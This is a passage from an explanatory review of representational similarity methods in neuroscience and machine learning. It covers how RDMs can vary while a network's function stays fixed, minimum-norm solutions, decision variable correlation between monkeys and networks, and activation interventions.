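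The researchers also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. Pairs of networks that differed more in offset had lower CKA similarity (r = −0.91), but a network's offset had no clear relation to how well it reproduced the images (r = 0.03).

This problem arises for properties such as orientation, position or hue, where shifting every stimulus by the same amount leaves the task unchanged. No comparable shift turns every animal into an object, so a test of animacy is probably safer. Even for orientation, the shift changes the task if the task treats upright pictures differently from sideways ones, as object recognition usually does. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that similarities also changed with rotation in three standard image models, but they present this only as proof that such changes can occur, not as evidence of how common or important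 the changes are.

If an RDM varies with the offset, training several copies of the network would reveal this, because their RDMs would differ. Subtracting input similarity, as Cui and colleagues do, can't in general remove the problem. A researcher could in principle make a comparison that doesn't depend on the offset, but would need to know the symmetry in advance. A linear probe for direction would succeed at every offset, but it would need new weights for each network.

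### When the task determines the matrix

The XOR and ring examples show that an RDM can vary while the function stays the same. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives exactly how much the RDM can vary in a two-layer linear network, where the hidden layer is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and each unit adds up its weighted inputs.

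This freedom exists because a layer's outgoing weights can compensate for changes to its incoming weights. Suppose a hidden layer represents four pictures with two units. One is +1 for animals and −1 for objects, and the other is +1 for large things and −1 for small ones. Multiplying the size unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But the squared distance between pictures that differ only in size rises from 4 to 400, and the layer's correlation with the animacy matrix falls from 0.50 to −0.49.

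A preference for small weights removes this freedom. For example, if an incoming and an outgoing weight must multiply to 1, the squares of 1 and 1 add up to 2, while the squares of 10 and 0.1 add up to about 100. Braun and colleagues sort the solutions with the lowest possible training error into one general class and three more restricted ones. In the table, ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and X contains all the training inputs.

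| Class of solution | What it minimises | Similarities in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing beyond the training error | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The whole mapping, ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activations and outgoing weights, ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | All weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |

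They illustrate the classes with a semantic hierarchy, a tree that divides items into groups and subgroups. The input for each item is a random list of numbers, so similar items don't have similar inputs. The correct output is a list of ones and zeros showing which branches of the tree the item belongs to. If the items included a sparrow, its output might have ones for "animal" and "bird" and a zero for "plant".

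In a general or least-squares solution, the researchers could arrange the items in the hidden layer in the shape of an elephant while the outputs stayed correct. The layer's similarities then had a clear structure unrelated to the tree. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items closer together in the tree were more similar, so a matrix based on the tree would fit well. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the similarities reflected both the tree and the random inputs. The activations of single units looked disorderly in both minimum-norm solutions, because rotating all the points together doesn't change their similarities.

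A good match with the tree is therefore evidence about the weights as well as the function. Braun and colleagues asked what might favour solutions whose similarities follow the task. They found that only resistance to noise in the weights singles out these solutions, which have the minimum representation norm. Good performance on new data doesn't, since elephant-shaped arrangements can generalise equally well, and neither does resistance to noise in the input, which every least-squares solution has. If a brain or network has to keep working while its connections fluctuate, this may be why its representations follow the structure of its tasks.

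The same freedom exists in at least some nonlinear networks. The researchers trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small weights, and the similarities between its hidden activations reflected the digit classes. They then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. A simpler method is to add hidden units with outgoing weights of zero. Whatever these units respond to, they alter the RDM but leave the network's outputs exactly the same.

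*Representation biases* gives an even more extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A system that worked this way could use a variable at every step, yet no simple analysis of its internal states would reveal that variable. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, which may be one reason learning systems don't work this way.

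These results show which solutions are possible, but not which ones training finds. Researchers put the elephants into the networks rather than finding them in ordinary ones. Training from small starting weights, or with a penalty on large ones, tends to produce solutions closer to the minimum-norm ones, which fits the results on rich and lazy learning in the spot task. A researcher who finds a poor match with a task matrix should therefore check how the network was initialised and trained before concluding that it doesn't compute the variable.

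### Comparing decisions instead of distances

The rescaled size unit distorts an RDM because the RDM's distances include everything that varies in the layer. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, propose comparing only what matters for a decision. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they train a linear classifier on each system's responses. The classifier gives every image a number, the decision variable, showing how far the image falls on the car side or the chair side. Any two accurate systems would agree that cars differ from chairs, so the method correlates the two systems' decision variables only across images of the same category. This measures whether the systems agree on, for example, which cars look most like chairs.

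The team applied this to recordings from IT and V4, an earlier visual area, in two monkeys that had viewed 3,200 images of eight kinds of object. After a correction for noise, the two monkeys' decision variables correlated at 0.57. For 43 networks trained on ImageNet, the average correlation with the monkeys was only 0.29, and the more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the lower its correlation tended to be (r = −0.70). Networks trained on larger collections averaged 0.24. Each network may separate the same categories as the monkeys do, but its decision variables for individual images match theirs only weakly.

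Qian and colleagues use a classifier whose decision variables stay the same if a unit's activations all grow tenfold, so it avoids the problem of the rescaled size unit. But they first reduce each system's responses to the 25 components with the most variance, because the classifier is unreliable with thousands of units and few images. This step can discard a hard feature with little variance. They report that their results hold under other settings, but the risk of losing such a feature depends on the network.

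Decision variable correlation is also open to the mimic effect. If the cars with the most chair-like outlines also have the most chair-like textures, a system that uses outline and a system that uses texture will rank them similarly. The monkeys were only looking at the images, so the decisions came from the researchers' classifier, and the animals might have made different ones. The method compares two systems on a given classification, so it can't replace a category matrix as a test of what dominates a layer.

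### Changing the layer

Matrices, probes and decision variables all describe activations, but they don't test what the network does with them. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in one of their networks. They computed the average difference between the layer's responses when a feature was present and when it was absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference and observed the output.

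Moving the activations along the easy feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature for every list, without changing any answer about the hard feature. Moving them along the hard feature's direction reversed every answer about the hard feature and none about the easy one, unless the move was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller move because its two values lie closer together. The network therefore used both features, although a comparison of RDMs would have detected mainly the easy one. Copying activations in Qwen2-VL was the same kind of test, and it also provided evidence that the match with the position matrix could not.

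Interventions can test only directions that researchers have already found. Researchers often look for candidates with principal components, regression or clustering, which favour features with high variance. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two largest components of a layer, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. A search limited to the first two components would have missed the hard feature, so later interventions would not have tested it.

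Lampinen and colleagues (2025) argue that a measure that ignores variance altogether would also mislead, because it would give the many directions in a layer that have no effect on the output as much weight as the useful ones. They warn that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the others, so that a researcher mistakes one of several mechanisms for the only one.

It recommends starting from a full description of the system's behaviour. This is easy in the small networks. Pushing the activations along the easy feature's direction leaves every answer about the hard feature unchanged, so something else in the layer must be producing those answers. Nobody has a complete list of behaviours for a brain or a large model, so the matrix and the intervention can both miss a variable that affects only untested behaviour.
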